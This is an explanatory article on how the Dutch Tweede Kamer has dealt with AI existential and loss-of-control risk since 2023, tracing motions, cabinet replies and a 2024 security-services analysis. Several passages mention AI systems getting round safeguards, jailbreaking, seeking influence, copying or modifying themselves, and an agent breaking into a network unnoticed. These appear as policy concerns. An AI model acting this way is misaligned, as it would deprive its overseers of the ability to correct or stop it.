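# AI existential risk in the Dutch House of Representatives since 2023

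## What can the Dutch House make a cabinet do about AI risk?

The Dutch House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer, is the directly elected, 150-member lower house of parliament. The ministers and state secretaries who form the cabinet answer to it. Since 2023, members of the House have tabled motions, put written questions and held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these touch on AI systems that escape human control or cause a catastrophe. None of these instruments binds the cabinet as a statute does, but they oblige a minister to take a public position, and a majority that feels strongly enough can force out a minister who refuses to act.

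### Words for risk

In motions on AI, MPs often refer to "risks" or "negative consequences" without saying how large or of what kind. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes harm on a very large scale whether or not humanity survives it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though such a system might do little harm. A catastrophe could also come from a system that obeys its user perfectly, if the user wants to build a weapon.

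Official Dutch papers often use the term "systemic risk", which fits none of these definitions. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), the Interior Ministry's cover letter to the cabinet's January 2024 paper on generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code), uses it in three ways. In one passage it means disruption of vital processes, and in another it means growing social and economic inequality. In a third, on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, it identifies the most powerful general-purpose models, whose makers must evaluate them and monitor serious incidents. A minister can therefore truthfully report progress on systemic risk without having done anything about loss of control.

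### Questions, debates and hearings

Written questions are the easiest instrument to use. A single member sends them to a minister, who answers in a published document. The answer commits the minister to specific wording, though it can be slow to arrive. On 10 June 2024 Queeny Rajkowski, a member for the liberal-conservative VVD, asked about a letter by AI company employees and about getting OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to be more open. The Tweede Kamer (2024) first published a notice of delay, and on 27 August civil servants at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, were still briefing their minister on the reply.

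Committees do the more sustained work. In a committee debate, members can question a minister on a subject within the committee's field, but they cannot table motions. Under the Rules of Procedure of the Tweede Kamer (2026), a member who wants a motion after such a debate has to announce it once the minister has given a first round of answers. The full House then holds a "two-minute debate", in which each parliamentary party has two minutes to speak, including reading its motions aloud. Many Dutch motions on AI come with almost no argument because members have so little time to speak and already debated the subject in committee weeks earlier.

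A committee can exchange views with invited guests at a round table or question them at a hearing, but neither ends in a decision that a cabinet must answer. Civil servants can attend only with the approval of the minister responsible for them. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Akkoord gevraagd op deelname van Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur aan rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamer* (2024) shows that officials had to ask the minister to let the inspectorate for digital infrastructure attend a round table on AI supervision on 10 October 2024.

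An initiative memorandum is a policy paper by a member, with proposals that the House can vote on. It takes more work than a motion but gets more time, because a committee can discuss it with the minister in a *notaoverleg*, a longer meeting on a policy document. Members can table motions during the meeting. A *notaoverleg* can also deal with other documents. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, tabled at one such meeting on 29 September 2025, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) asked for a council of independent AI experts.

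### Why a motion does not bind, and why ministers still care

*Handleiding Controlerende taak van de Tweede Kamer* (2020), a teaching guide for schools from the Dutch civic education centre ProDemos, sets out the fixed pattern of a motion. After the words "having heard the debate", a preamble gives facts ("noting that") and reasons ("considering that"). The motion then "requests the government" to take a concrete action. In a motion on AI risk, a member can therefore put a grave warning in the preamble but request only a modest action. The House votes on the whole text, but the cabinet has only the requested action to carry out.

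A motion is legally weak because it only asks the government to act. It comes from one chamber alone and does not change the law. Bills have their own chapter in the Rules of Procedure, with committee reports, amendments and separate votes, while motions appear among the rules for debate. If a cabinet ignores a motion, the House's remedy is political. Sandra Beckerman, a Socialist Party member, once complained that the cabinet had not carried out, or had only partly carried out, many adopted motions on support for residents of Groningen and Drenthe. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she then tabled another motion asking the government to carry out the earlier ones.

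The House has political force because the cabinet depends on it. This shows most clearly in the advice a minister gives on each motion before the vote. The Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2022), a letter from the Speaker to members, set out the kinds of advice used in 2023. A revised version, the Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024), asked the cabinet to use a new list from 19 November 2024.

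| Advice | What the minister means | In 2023 | Since 19 November 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Oordeel Kamer* (left to the House) | No objection, and the motion adds something to existing policy | Yes | Yes |
| *Ontraden* (advised against) | Objection to the content | Yes, and in practice for other reasons too | Only for objections of substance |
| *Onaanvaardbaar* (unacceptable) | Fundamental objection; adoption could have consequences for the position of the minister or the cabinet | Yes | Yes |
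| *Overnemen* (taken over) | Full agreement with preamble and request; no vote unless a member objects | Yes | Still possible, but no longer on the list |
| *Aanhouden* (hold over) or *ontijdig* (untimely) | The motion comes too early, or addresses the wrong minister | A request to wait | "Untimely", if the member will not wait |
| *Overbodig* (superfluous) | Existing policy or an earlier promise already covers it | No | Yes |

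Members may vote as they like, whatever the cabinet advises. The 2024 letter also changed what happens after the vote. If the House adopts a motion that the cabinet advised against because of its content, the cabinet must report as soon as possible, without being asked, on how it is carrying the motion out. After any other advice, even if the minister welcomed the motion, a member who wants such a report has to request it through the committee.

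Members table so many motions that each one carries less weight. By 2022 they were tabling well over 4,000 a year, according to a letter from the Speaker that year. In 2018 a state commission on the parliamentary system had concluded that members increasingly used motions to raise their own profile. A motion may pass because a majority wants something done, or only because nobody saw a reason to object.

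### Changing, delaying and closing a motion

After tabling a motion, a member can still amend it before the vote, and the new version gets a new number. The member can also hold the motion over, which postpones the vote. Ministers often suggest this when a policy paper is on its way. In September 2023 Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, wanted each ministry to analyse the effects of AI on jobs, policymaking and ways of working. Prime Minister Mark Rutte expected a lot of bureaucracy and asked Dassen to hold the motion over until the cabinet's paper on generative AI appeared, as the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported. Motions that stay on hold eventually lapse. In the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden (stemmingen)*, the Speaker reads out a list of lapsed motions by number just before a round of votes.

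Once the House has adopted a motion, the responsible ministry decides when to call it finished. In its annual report for 2023, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2024) lists motions and marks each one either "in hand" or "dealt with", usually with the number of the paper that dealt with it. A motion on banning imports of woody biomass from Russia, which the House voted on in April 2022, was still listed as "in hand" two years later. "Dealt with" means that the ministry has sent the House something it regards as an answer, and a member who disagrees has to reopen the matter.

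### The cabinets since 2023

The House has made requests on AI to three cabinets: Rutte's fourth, Dick Schoof's, and the one in office in 2026. At the start of 2023, AI was the shared responsibility of two members of Rutte's cabinet, Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy Micky Adriaansens and State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation Alexandra van Huffelen. By September 2023 the cabinet had resigned and was staying on as a caretaker until its successor was sworn in.

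The cabinet kept working on AI as a caretaker, but the House could get less from it by passing a motion. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen both signed the January 2024 letter on generative AI, which left decisions on possible new measures, and the money for them, largely to the next cabinet. Adriaansens still signed the ministry's annual report, which the House received on 15 May 2024. By 27 August the ministry's civil servants were referring to Adriaansens as the former minister, and on 2 September Dirk Beljaarts, of Schoof's cabinet, answered written questions from the Tweede Kamer (2024) as Minister of Economic Affairs. A request made in spring 2023 could thus come due under a caretaker cabinet, and any unfinished work could pass to people who had never debated it.

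### One motion from start to finish

On 25 January 2023 the committee for Digital Affairs debated AI with Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, prompted by a report from the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body. Four members were present (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The two-minute debate followed on 28 March, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Rajkowski opened with chatbots that had told users "I want to be human" and with that morning's newspaper story about a suicide in Belgium, allegedly at a chatbot's urging. Danai van Weerdenburg of the radical-right PVV objected that AI could not yet think for itself, but added that it might one day, "hopefully not". The debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, came no closer than this exchange to discussing loss of control.

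The motion Rajkowski (2023) tabled that day, *Motie van het lid Rajkowski* (paper 26 643, no. 997), is more sober than the speech. Its preamble states that AI is developing ever faster and more people are using it, that regulation is lagging behind, and that the European AI Act and new product liability rules may take some time to arrive. The motion asks the cabinet to list "which negative consequences and excesses" the use of AI can bring for Dutch society. It also asks the cabinet to talk to organisations about how they are taking responsibility for reducing AI's risks to society ahead of the AI Act, and to inform the House by the summer of 2023 at the latest.

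Adriaansens shared the concerns and left the motion to the House. The minister gave the same advice on a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the social-liberal D66, which asked for an overall vision on new AI products. Adriaansens endorsed the purpose of Van Weerdenburg's own motion, for a national AI coordination centre, but advised against it because existing bodies already did this work. Under the 2024 list, the motion might well have counted as "superfluous".

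By the vote on 4 April, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had co-signed each other's motions. No. 997 became no. 1002, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023), with the extra signature as the only change. Every party voted for no. 1002 except the small Van Haga group, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). The motion for a coordination centre had the support of fifteen parties and groups but failed because all four coalition parties voted against it. The coalition voted in line with the minister's advice on all three motions.

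The cabinet's answer is harder to follow. On 7 July 2023 Van Huffelen sent the House a long letter, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), mostly about algorithms in government. In it she promised a paper on generative AI before the end of the year and credited the other motion, now no. 1003, but did not mention no. 1002. The paper arrived on 18 January 2024 with a cover letter that again credited only no. 1003 by name. No. 1002 is listed in an annex, Rijksoverheid's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, under a heading for motions "(partly) dealt with or addressed". The annex reprints both requests but does not specify which of them the cabinet had met, or where.

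Three questions help in judging this motion, and they apply equally to the others that the House has adopted on AI.

The motion obliged the cabinet, politically though not legally, to draw up a list, hold some talks and report by a date. It named no organisation and set no standard for "taking responsibility", so a cabinet could meet both requests in full without making any AI system safer.

The cabinet delivered most of a list of harms, at least for generative AI. The January 2024 cover letter covers disinformation, discrimination, privacy, job losses, market power and energy use, among others. On the talks, the July letter mentions expert sessions and an invitation to private parties to join a sounding board, and the January letter names companies and AI developers among those who helped write the paper. But consulting a company on a policy paper is not the same as asking what it is doing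 to reduce risk, and neither letter reports any company's answer to that question.

The list would probably have appeared without motion no. 1002. On the day Rajkowski tabled it, Adriaansens told the House that the government was already researching generative AI under its digital work programme. Van Huffelen separately promised a study of AI's impact on society, in reply to a question from Van Weerdenburg. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) had also asked for a vision that covered "the risks of new AI products", in a motion that the cabinet named as a reason for its paper. Only the talks with organisations were specific to no. 1002, and they left the least trace.

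## What did the House ask for in 2023, and what did it get?

Just before the AI debate of 28 March 2023, the House held another two-minute debate, on how central government uses algorithms. In that debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled motion no. 986, on research into AI safety. It is the only one of the fourteen motions tabled in the two debates that contains the terms "AI safety" or "AI alignment". The House adopted it unanimously, but evidence that the cabinet acted on it is hard to find.

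### The motion on AI safety research

Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for the debate because of worries about TikTok. She first read a motion on who may see the personal data the government collects, which left seventeen seconds for motion no. 986, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). Van Huffelen offered to take over the motion on personal data because it matched existing policy, while no. 986 went to a vote.

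In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government "to consider how it can encourage new scientific research" in AI safety, "for example at an organisation such as NWO", the Dutch research council. The preamble cites the rapid development of AI and a warning from the Scientific Council for Government Policy that AI applications should fit society's norms and values. It uses the English term "AI alignment" for this idea and concludes that alignment calls for new research, "also known as AI safety research".

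In technical research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Safety research also covers ways to test, monitor and correct such a system. Dekker-Abdulaziz's definition is wider. It would include a study of how to keep a very capable system from resisting correction, but also a study of a welfare algorithm that discriminates. Most of the other speakers had come to talk about discrimination. Leijten of the Socialist Party described an algorithm in Rotterdam that gave a high fraud score to single women on benefits with a second nationality. Leijten asked Dekker-Abdulaziz about the motion on personal data, but nobody asked about alignment.

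The request is also easy to satisfy. The government only has to "consider how" it can encourage research, and NWO is only an example. The motion sets no amount or deadline and does not ask the cabinet to report back.

All parties voted for it on 4 April, including the Van Haga group, the only group to oppose no. 1002. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) records ten votes on motions from the debate, five of them rejections. One rejected motion would have equipped the data protection authority to supervise algorithms. Another would have required public bodies to register all their high-risk algorithms before the end of the year.

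The House also unanimously adopted a specific motion by Slootweg of the Christian Democratic CDA, which gave all public bodies two years to start telling residents which personal data and algorithms were used in a decision. No. 986 asked for very little by comparison, so its unanimous adoption is weak evidence that members held any particular view on AI safety.

### Did any research money follow?

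The January 2024 paper on generative AI was an opportunity to report on motion no. 986, but the motion is not among the four on the Rijksoverheid list annexed to the paper.

A second opportunity came when the committee for Digital Affairs sent written questions about the paper on 16 February 2024. Van Huffelen answered them on 27 June. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), paper 26 643, no. 1202, the cabinet names several research programmes but links none of them to motion no. 986. A ministry can carry out a request without citing it, so the programmes are still worth comparing with what the motion asked for.

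The cabinet mentions NWO itself twice, both times describing its open calls as a way to finance "digital innovation" in AI. It does so in answers to questions about which AI specialism the Netherlands has to offer and about the country's competitive position. Neither answer describes a call for safety research.

ROBUST, a ten-year programme on trustworthy machine learning, is a better match in subject. It is to set up 17 research labs and train 170 doctoral candidates. But motion no. 986 cannot have been its cause, because the House adopted the motion only in April 2023. The programme started early that year, and one of that size takes more than a few weeks to plan and fund.

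The timing is less of a problem for the ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. The first five also started in early 2023, but a new call was open in June 2024. It covered what current and future AI law would mean for fields such as health care and the energy transition. That might count as research into "norms and values", but it has little to do with whether people can control an AI system.

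The government also has an AI validation team, whose developers build benchmarks and tools, for instance to detect bias. The cabinet mentioned it when the farmers' party BBB asked about jailbreaking, the use of prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Van Huffelen conceded that no defence against this was completely reliable. The team's work comes closest to practical safety testing, but it advises policymakers and has no power to make companies open up their models. Its work is also not really the new scientific research, at a body like NWO, that Dekker-Abdulaziz had in mind.

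In its answers, the cabinet said it had granted €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, and €160.5 million for AiNed, a programme to speed up the development and use of AI. It gave no figure for AI safety research. This evidence gives no reason to think that motion no. 986 led to any call or budget. The cabinet may well have "considered" the matter internally, and the motion's wording did not require it to do more.

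### Dassen's analysis for every ministry

Dassen's motion (paper 36 410, no. 53) followed in September 2023, in the House's annual general debate after the presentation of the budget. It asked for "an impact analysis per ministry" covering the government's own use of AI and the effects of AI on "the jobs of the future", policymaking and ways of working. Computable reported that Dassen also wanted the analysis to cover climate and human rights. Rutte asked Dassen to hold the motion over, but Dassen declined, and a large majority adopted it.

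The request could have mattered for loss of control and catastrophe, though it mentions neither. It would have required each ministry, including those responsible for defence and vital infrastructure, to work out what AI might do in its own field.

The cabinet first put the motion on its January 2024 list of those "(partly)" dealt with. In February Volt asked whether the cabinet thought it had carried out the motion in full and, if so, why. Van Huffelen sent the House a general letter on digital affairs on 9 April (26 643, no. 1149), and in June she repeated its explanation. Because the motion was so broad, the cabinet had dealt with it "in various ways". According to the Tweede Kamer report of the exchange, there were three:

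- the paper on generative AI, which discusses possible effects in many policy areas;
- a study of generative AI by the Rathenau Instituut, which researches technology and society, commissioned by the Interior Ministry;
- a request to the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers and unions advise the government, for advice on AI's effects on productivity, jobs, incomes and the quality of work.

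The paper was already in preparation when Dassen tabled the motion, and the Rathenau study also fulfilled Van Huffelen's earlier promise to Van Weerdenburg. Of the three, only the request to the SER, which the cabinet sent in January 2024, could have started with Dassen. The request does cover the jobs of the future, and the cabinet expected the advice in early 2025.

None of the three is a ministry-by-ministry analysis. In reply to a question from D66, Van Huffelen mentioned that the health minister had ordered a first survey of the opportunities and risks of generative AI in care. This is much closer to what Dassen asked for, but it covers only one ministry, and the cabinet did not present it as part of its response to the motion.

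A general paper can only describe what might happen in, say, health care or policing. It does not oblige the minister concerned to say which risks the ministry has found and what it will do about them. The cabinet's approach is still defensible, because AI raises many of the same problems in every department and a dozen separate reports would have overlapped. When Volt asked whether the motion had been carried out in full, Van Huffelen did not give a plain yes or no.

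The cabinet could be blunter when a motion asked for something specific. The House had earlier adopted a motion by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz against disruptive recommendation algorithms, which select what users see online (paper 30 821, no. 193). According to the VVD's questions in the same exchange, the cabinet had written that it would not carry out such a ban. The cabinet did not need to refuse Dassen's motion, because it could point to work already under way.

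### Motions on extinction or a pause

None of the fourteen motions of 28 March, including the six that the House rejected, uses the word "existential" or asks for a pause in AI development. The same is true of Dassen's request and of *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (26 643, no. 1075), the motion of 18 October 2023 that raised the idea of an advisory body on AI. The word "existential" does appear in the committee's questions of February 2024. By then a general election had brought new members into the House, some of them from Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC), a new centrist party.

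### What the January 2024 paper said about the long term

The paper on generative AI resulted from Dekker-Abdulaziz's other successful motion of 2023, which asked for an overall vision. In the debate on it, she said that the big technology companies seemed to be in a race to market the best AI application, and that the government's 2019 AI action plan was long out of date. Her examples were fraud in education and changes in the labour market. Nothing in the Tweede Kamer record of that debate suggests that she wanted the vision to cover human extinction.

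The paper's first principle is that people should develop and use generative AI safely. It also discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can reason, plan and learn across a wide range of domains and performs at or above human level. The cabinet's main response, under the heading "closely following all developments", was a plan to monitor the technology and its social and economic effects. According to NSC, the paper also said the Netherlands would argue internationally for audits of the largest models before their release.

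Three parties found this insufficient. GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour group, called the passage on AGI "not very concrete" and asked whether the cabinet was working on a strategy. NSC warned that people might lose control of a general, adaptive AI, with consequences ranging from "socially disruptive to existentially threatening". It gave sabotage of vital infrastructure as an example. Volt thought the paper paid too little attention to existential risk, and asked the cabinet to consider it and address it in the text.

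### The answers of June 2024

GroenLinks-PvdA did not get a strategy. Van Huffelen wrote that scientists agreed AGI did not yet exist but disagreed about whether and when it would. The cabinet thought that if a model did show signs of AGI, the dangers could count as "systemic risks" under the AI Act, which would then require the model's supplier to identify and reduce them.

NSC asked for a fuller account of safe AI in an international context. In its reply, the cabinet listed the AI Act, the international AI summits and work at the United Nations, and mentioned a balance between opportunities and risks. NSC also argued for a risk-based international AI strategy, similar to the existing one for cybersecurity. The cabinet did not respond to this proposal, which NSC had presented as an opinion rather than a question.

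Volt received the fullest reply. The cabinet cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers and reported that a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5 per cent. It added that there was little agreement on the exact probability or on when such risks might arise. Such a survey collects opinions and cannot measure the danger itself. The cabinet wrote that it "acknowledges" the long-term threats of AI systems and that it was best to treat them as one of the risks its policy covers.

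The government mainly argued that different risks often need the same remedies. It mentioned research to make models safer and more transparent, international agreements and standards, and monitoring of what AI systems can do. It said all of these were already under way and covered in the paper. It did not commit to the revision Volt had requested.

The argument is partly right. A test for whether a model deceives its users helps against both ordinary fraud and loss of control. But a label on AI-generated images helps against disinformation and does nothing about a system that people can no longer switch off. The cabinet's examples do not include a limit on building such systems, which would address loss of control directly. The cabinet also mentions safety research but, oddly, does not report on the research the House had requested almost fifteen months earlier in motion no. 986.

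The cabinet relied on the AI Act for enforcement. The evaluations that the Act requires include deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to the cabinet, the duty to identify and reduce systemic risks "naturally" means that companies must also weigh existential risks. The cabinet was less definite elsewhere in the same document, where it suggested that a model that kept sending users to unreliable websites might also pose a systemic risk, depending on codes of practice not yet written. The European Commission's AI Office, not the Netherlands, supervises these models and can take one off the market. The rules for them would not apply until a year after the Act took effect.

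The cabinet told Volt that the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes or only for research and innovation. These are large exceptions for existential risk. A company might, for example, lose control of a model while still testing it in its own laboratory.

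## What did the 2024 motion on losing control of AI commit the government to?

In April 2024, NSC member Six Dijkstra submitted a motion asking the government for an overview of how AI could threaten Dutch society and democracy, with measures to make the country more resilient, and for an international AI strategy. The motion's preamble mentions a risk that people lose control of advanced autonomous systems. NSC had already warned about this in written questions in February, which Van Huffelen had not yet answered when the motion was submitted. The security services published an analysis in December 2024, and the strategy followed in July 2026.

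### The debate of 22 April 2024

Six Dijkstra tabled the motion at a *notaoverleg* on general digital policy. The six members present spent most of the meeting on children's screen time, age checks for online purchases, outdated government software and internet access (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een notaoverleg*, 2024).

He spoke first and began with the opportunities, such as a language model that could help MPs navigate parliamentary papers. He said deepfakes and fake news could already do damage, but his party worried more about the next generations of AI. He described "autonomous, self-learning agents", AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and said people would lose control of them because AI could get round the safeguards. Harm could then come from a lack of control as well as from malice. He asked what anyone could do once "the big red off switch" stopped working.

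His examples were mostly about malice. He cited recent research in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of digital vulnerabilities when given a text description, while earlier models could exploit none. He also mentioned malware that adapts to avoid detection, intruders in NL-Alert, the government's emergency alert system for mobile phones, and an arms race in drones and target selection. The only example plainly about loss of control was an AI assistant with access to a user's location, camera and personal data that "is no longer within our control".

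Six Dijkstra sought a diplomatic remedy because most AI is developed outside the European Union and, in his view, would continue to be. He asked Van Huffelen what she had learned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain the year before. He also called for scenarios showing where Dutch society and democracy would be vulnerable to disruption by AI.

The other members said little about the subject. Valize of the PVV and Van der Werf of D66 interrupted him with questions about shop cameras and children's phones. Rajkowski endorsed his point on AI diplomacy "for brevity's sake". Ceder of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, also signed the motion but used his speaking time to discuss social media and age checks.

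Van Huffelen said that what AI could already do was impressive and also frightening, and that she could not offer one clear answer. She said the government had to follow the technology closely, apply the European rules properly and, if necessary, press the button "that we do still have". She did not explain what the button was or who could press it. The European Commission was due to gain the power to take a model off the market, but using it would not switch off a copy running on another continent.

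She was more sober about Bletchley Park. She said the AI companies there had committed to opening their models "somewhat more" to outside safety research, a phrase she repeated for emphasis. She added that many companies were not doing so.

Six Dijkstra had asked how AI might disrupt the Netherlands. The state secretary said she would gladly map the scenarios, but then offered instead to keep the House informed about international talks at the United Nations, the G20, the G7 and the EU. He had used up most of his speaking time and did not object. In the second round he read out his motion without further argument. It was the first of seven motions at the meeting. Another, from Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, dealt with algorithms that select people for fraud checks, and the other five had nothing to do with AI.

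Rajkowski briefly returned to the matter. She said that the Scientific Council for Government Policy had recommended AI diplomacy, and that she wanted to hear more concretely what the Netherlands was trying to achieve.

### One text with two numbers

On 14 May 2024 the motion got a new number because Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA had become its fourth signatory. It changed from no. 1151, *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski, 2024), to no. 1160, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024). The text stayed the same, although the new title calls the motion "amended". Under House practice an added signature is enough for a new number, as with Rajkowski's motion in 2023.

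Kathmann had chaired most of the April meeting and said nothing there about losing control of AI. But her party had already found the cabinet too vague on AGI, so her support was not very surprising. It gave the motion signatories from both left and right.

Officials kept using both numbers, so tracing what happened next requires both. Civil servants at the Ministry of Justice and Security still cited no. 1151 in December 2024, seven months after its replacement, while the ministers who sent the strategy in 2026 cited no. 1160. The cabinet accepted the task, and in its December 2025 reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises on foreign policy, it described the strategy as something it had promised in response to no. 1160.

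### What the preamble warns of and what the motion requests

The preamble notes that most advanced AI development takes place outside the Netherlands and Europe. It says that further development could disrupt society, for example through automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance or large-scale disinformation campaigns, all of which involve people using AI against other people. It then adds that there is also a risk of people losing their grip on advanced autonomous systems.

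The Dutch expression, *grip verliezen*, is broader than the technical term "loss of control". It fits a system that nobody can switch off, but it would also fit a hospital that no longer understands the software it depends on. Six Dijkstra's remark about the off switch shows that he had the first sense in mind, but the remark is in the debate record, not the motion. The motion does not mention extinction or any other permanent catastrophe.

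In the first request, Six Dijkstra and colleagues ask the government to map how AI developments "can threaten our society and the democratic constitutional state" and which measures the Netherlands could adopt to increase resilience. The request is so broad that a report on hacking and disinformation alone would satisfy it. A minister who took the preamble seriously would include loss of control, but the request does not require it. The text also omits the scenarios that Six Dijkstra had wanted.

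The second request goes further than anything the House had adopted on AI in 2023. It asks for an international AI strategy, to supplement the existing international cyber strategy, for the diplomacy needed "to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems" worldwide. The Dutch verb translated as "counter", *tegengaan*, means to oppose or prevent. Read literally, the motion asks Dutch diplomats to work against both the building and the use of certain AI systems anywhere in the world.

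The motion does not define "disruptive" or "autonomous", which its phrase combines from two successive considerations in the preamble. The phrase could mean weapons that choose their own targets, malware that spreads by itself, or general-purpose agents that their makers can no longer correct. Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons for years, so a cabinet that read the motion as being about weapons could fill a strategy with work already in progress. Trying to stop companies from building uncontrollable general-purpose agents would be a new and much more contentious policy.

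The motion also commits the government to less than its wording suggests, because it calls for a strategy rather than a result. A cabinet can comply by publishing a strategy, even if no foreign government or company changes course. The motion also sets no deadline, whereas Rajkowski's 2023 motion gave the cabinet until the summer.

### The security services' analysis

On 9 December 2024 the Minister of Justice and Security in Schoof's cabinet sent the House an analysis of AI and national security (30 821, no. 252). The general intelligence service (AIVD), the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) wrote it for a broad public.

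*Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), by the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, describes how AI could harm each of the six interests that the Dutch government uses to define national security.

| Security interest | What the services found in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Territorial, including digital networks | States already build AI into weapons; hackers use language models to find targets and to write phishing emails and malware |
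| Physical | No substantial threat yet; later risks include terrorists with military AI, sabotage of self-driving cars, and chemical or biological weapons |
| Economic | Growing dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI |
| Ecological | No malicious actor uses AI to damage nature; AI computers do need a lot of power and cooling water |
| Social and political stability | Disinformation, foreign influence campaigns, extremist propaganda and discriminatory decisions |
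| International legal order | A technology race, mainly between the United States and China, which may shift the balance of power |

The six headings come from a guide to national risk assessment, which lists criteria for each interest, such as the number of deaths, the financial cost or the disruption of daily life. Analysts use these criteria to decide whether an event endangers national security. The services borrowed the headings but did not apply the criteria. In an annex they state that they have not established to what degree AI is a threat, only how it could become one. Their main conclusion, that AI "very likely" strengthens existing threats, therefore does not show whether the government should worry more about fake videos or about biological weapons.

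The services did not work out any scenarios either. A scenario would trace a chain of events, say from an infected government network to a power cut, and show who could intervene at each step. Their analysis gives short examples instead. On biological weapons, it cites a test by the research organisation RAND, which found that the language models of the time could not help to make them, but it also mentions that other researchers had used generative AI to design biologically active proteins that do not occur in nature. On cyberattacks, it mentions experts who fear that AI may one day carry out an entire attack by itself.

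The services' analysis is strongest on democracy, where they had actual cases to cite. In July 2024 the two intelligence services and the Dutch police helped disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI to create false profiles on the social network X. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a phone message, probably with a faked voice of President Biden, telling them not to vote in the primary. The services wrote that AI had probably increased the volume and reach of extremist propaganda, but they doubted that it was leading more people to radicalise.

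The analysis answers the first half of the first request reasonably well but covers the second half, on resilience, in far less detail. It mentions that AI can help defenders spot unusual network traffic and that the Ministry of Defence has a strategy for data science and AI. It has no chapter on what the Netherlands should do and no list of measures for the House to choose from.

### "Very small": the finding on loss of control

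In the services' view, the danger comes from how people apply AI and what they intend, not from the technology itself. This view suits phishing and propaganda, but it hardly accounts for a system that does harm nobody intended.

They do allow for it to some extent. Their conclusion warns that careless development and use, combined with models that are increasingly hard to understand, could have effects ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes. Earlier, they write that people do not understand how modern language models reach their decisions, and call this a large and "possibly dangerous" shortcoming. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is harmless until someone misuses it.

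The services discuss AI taking control in section 3.2, a look ahead of about a page. They describe two routes that some experts fear: people leaving more and more important decisions to AI systems, and the systems seeking to extend their own influence. Such systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and modify themselves. The services wrote that no existing system could do this, although recent research showed that advanced new models could carry out some of the relevant tasks.

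From this they concluded that autonomous AI able to gain control over people was "for the time being" no threat to national security. They did not rule it out, but the idea was disputed, and for now they considered the chance that it would ever affect national security "very small". They expected that people who deliberately misuse AI would mostly determine its effect on Dutch security in the coming years.

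In 2024 this was a defensible forecast, and the services were right to separate what systems could do from what experts feared. But they gave little support for calling the likelihood "very small". They did not use the risk method that would have required them to state a likelihood and an impact, and they cited no estimate, either their own or anyone else's. Disagreement among experts makes the likelihood uncertain, which does not by itself justify calling it low.

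Section 3.2 also examines a narrower danger than the motion did. Six Dijkstra and his co-signatories were worried about people losing control of AI systems, while the services assessed whether AI would gain control over people. The section reaches no conclusion about AI that escapes human control without controlling anybody, such as an agent that breaks into a computer network against its maker's wishes and whose maker fails to notice for a week.

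The services go further in the introduction, where they write that "extreme images" do not do justice to the facts and that AI will "certainly not" mean the end of humanity. Nothing in the following chapters supports "certainly", and it is hard to reconcile with section 3.2, which leaves open that AI might take control. There may be reasons to distrust the survey of AI researchers on extinction that the previous cabinet had cited to the House in June 2024, but the services do not discuss it. Within six months, members of the House had thus received one official paper that acknowledged long-term threats from AI and another that briefly dismissed the worst of them.

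### How the cabinet accounted for the motion

The documents differ on whether the analysis was meant to carry out the motion. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota aanbiedingsbrief analyse van het effect van AI op de nationale veiligheid* (2024), dated 3 December, civil servants advised their minister to send the analysis to the House and wrote that it "partly" carried out motion no. 1151. They may have meant only that it dealt with one of the motion's two requests. But their paraphrase of that request mentioned the threats to society and democracy and left out the resilience measures.

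The letter the House received six days later, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Van Weel, 2024), did not contain that qualification or mention the motion at all. The minister wrote that the findings would play a part in any change of course in the Security Strategy for the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the government's general plan for national security. That process could have led to resilience measures, but the letter did not specify any or say when they would come.

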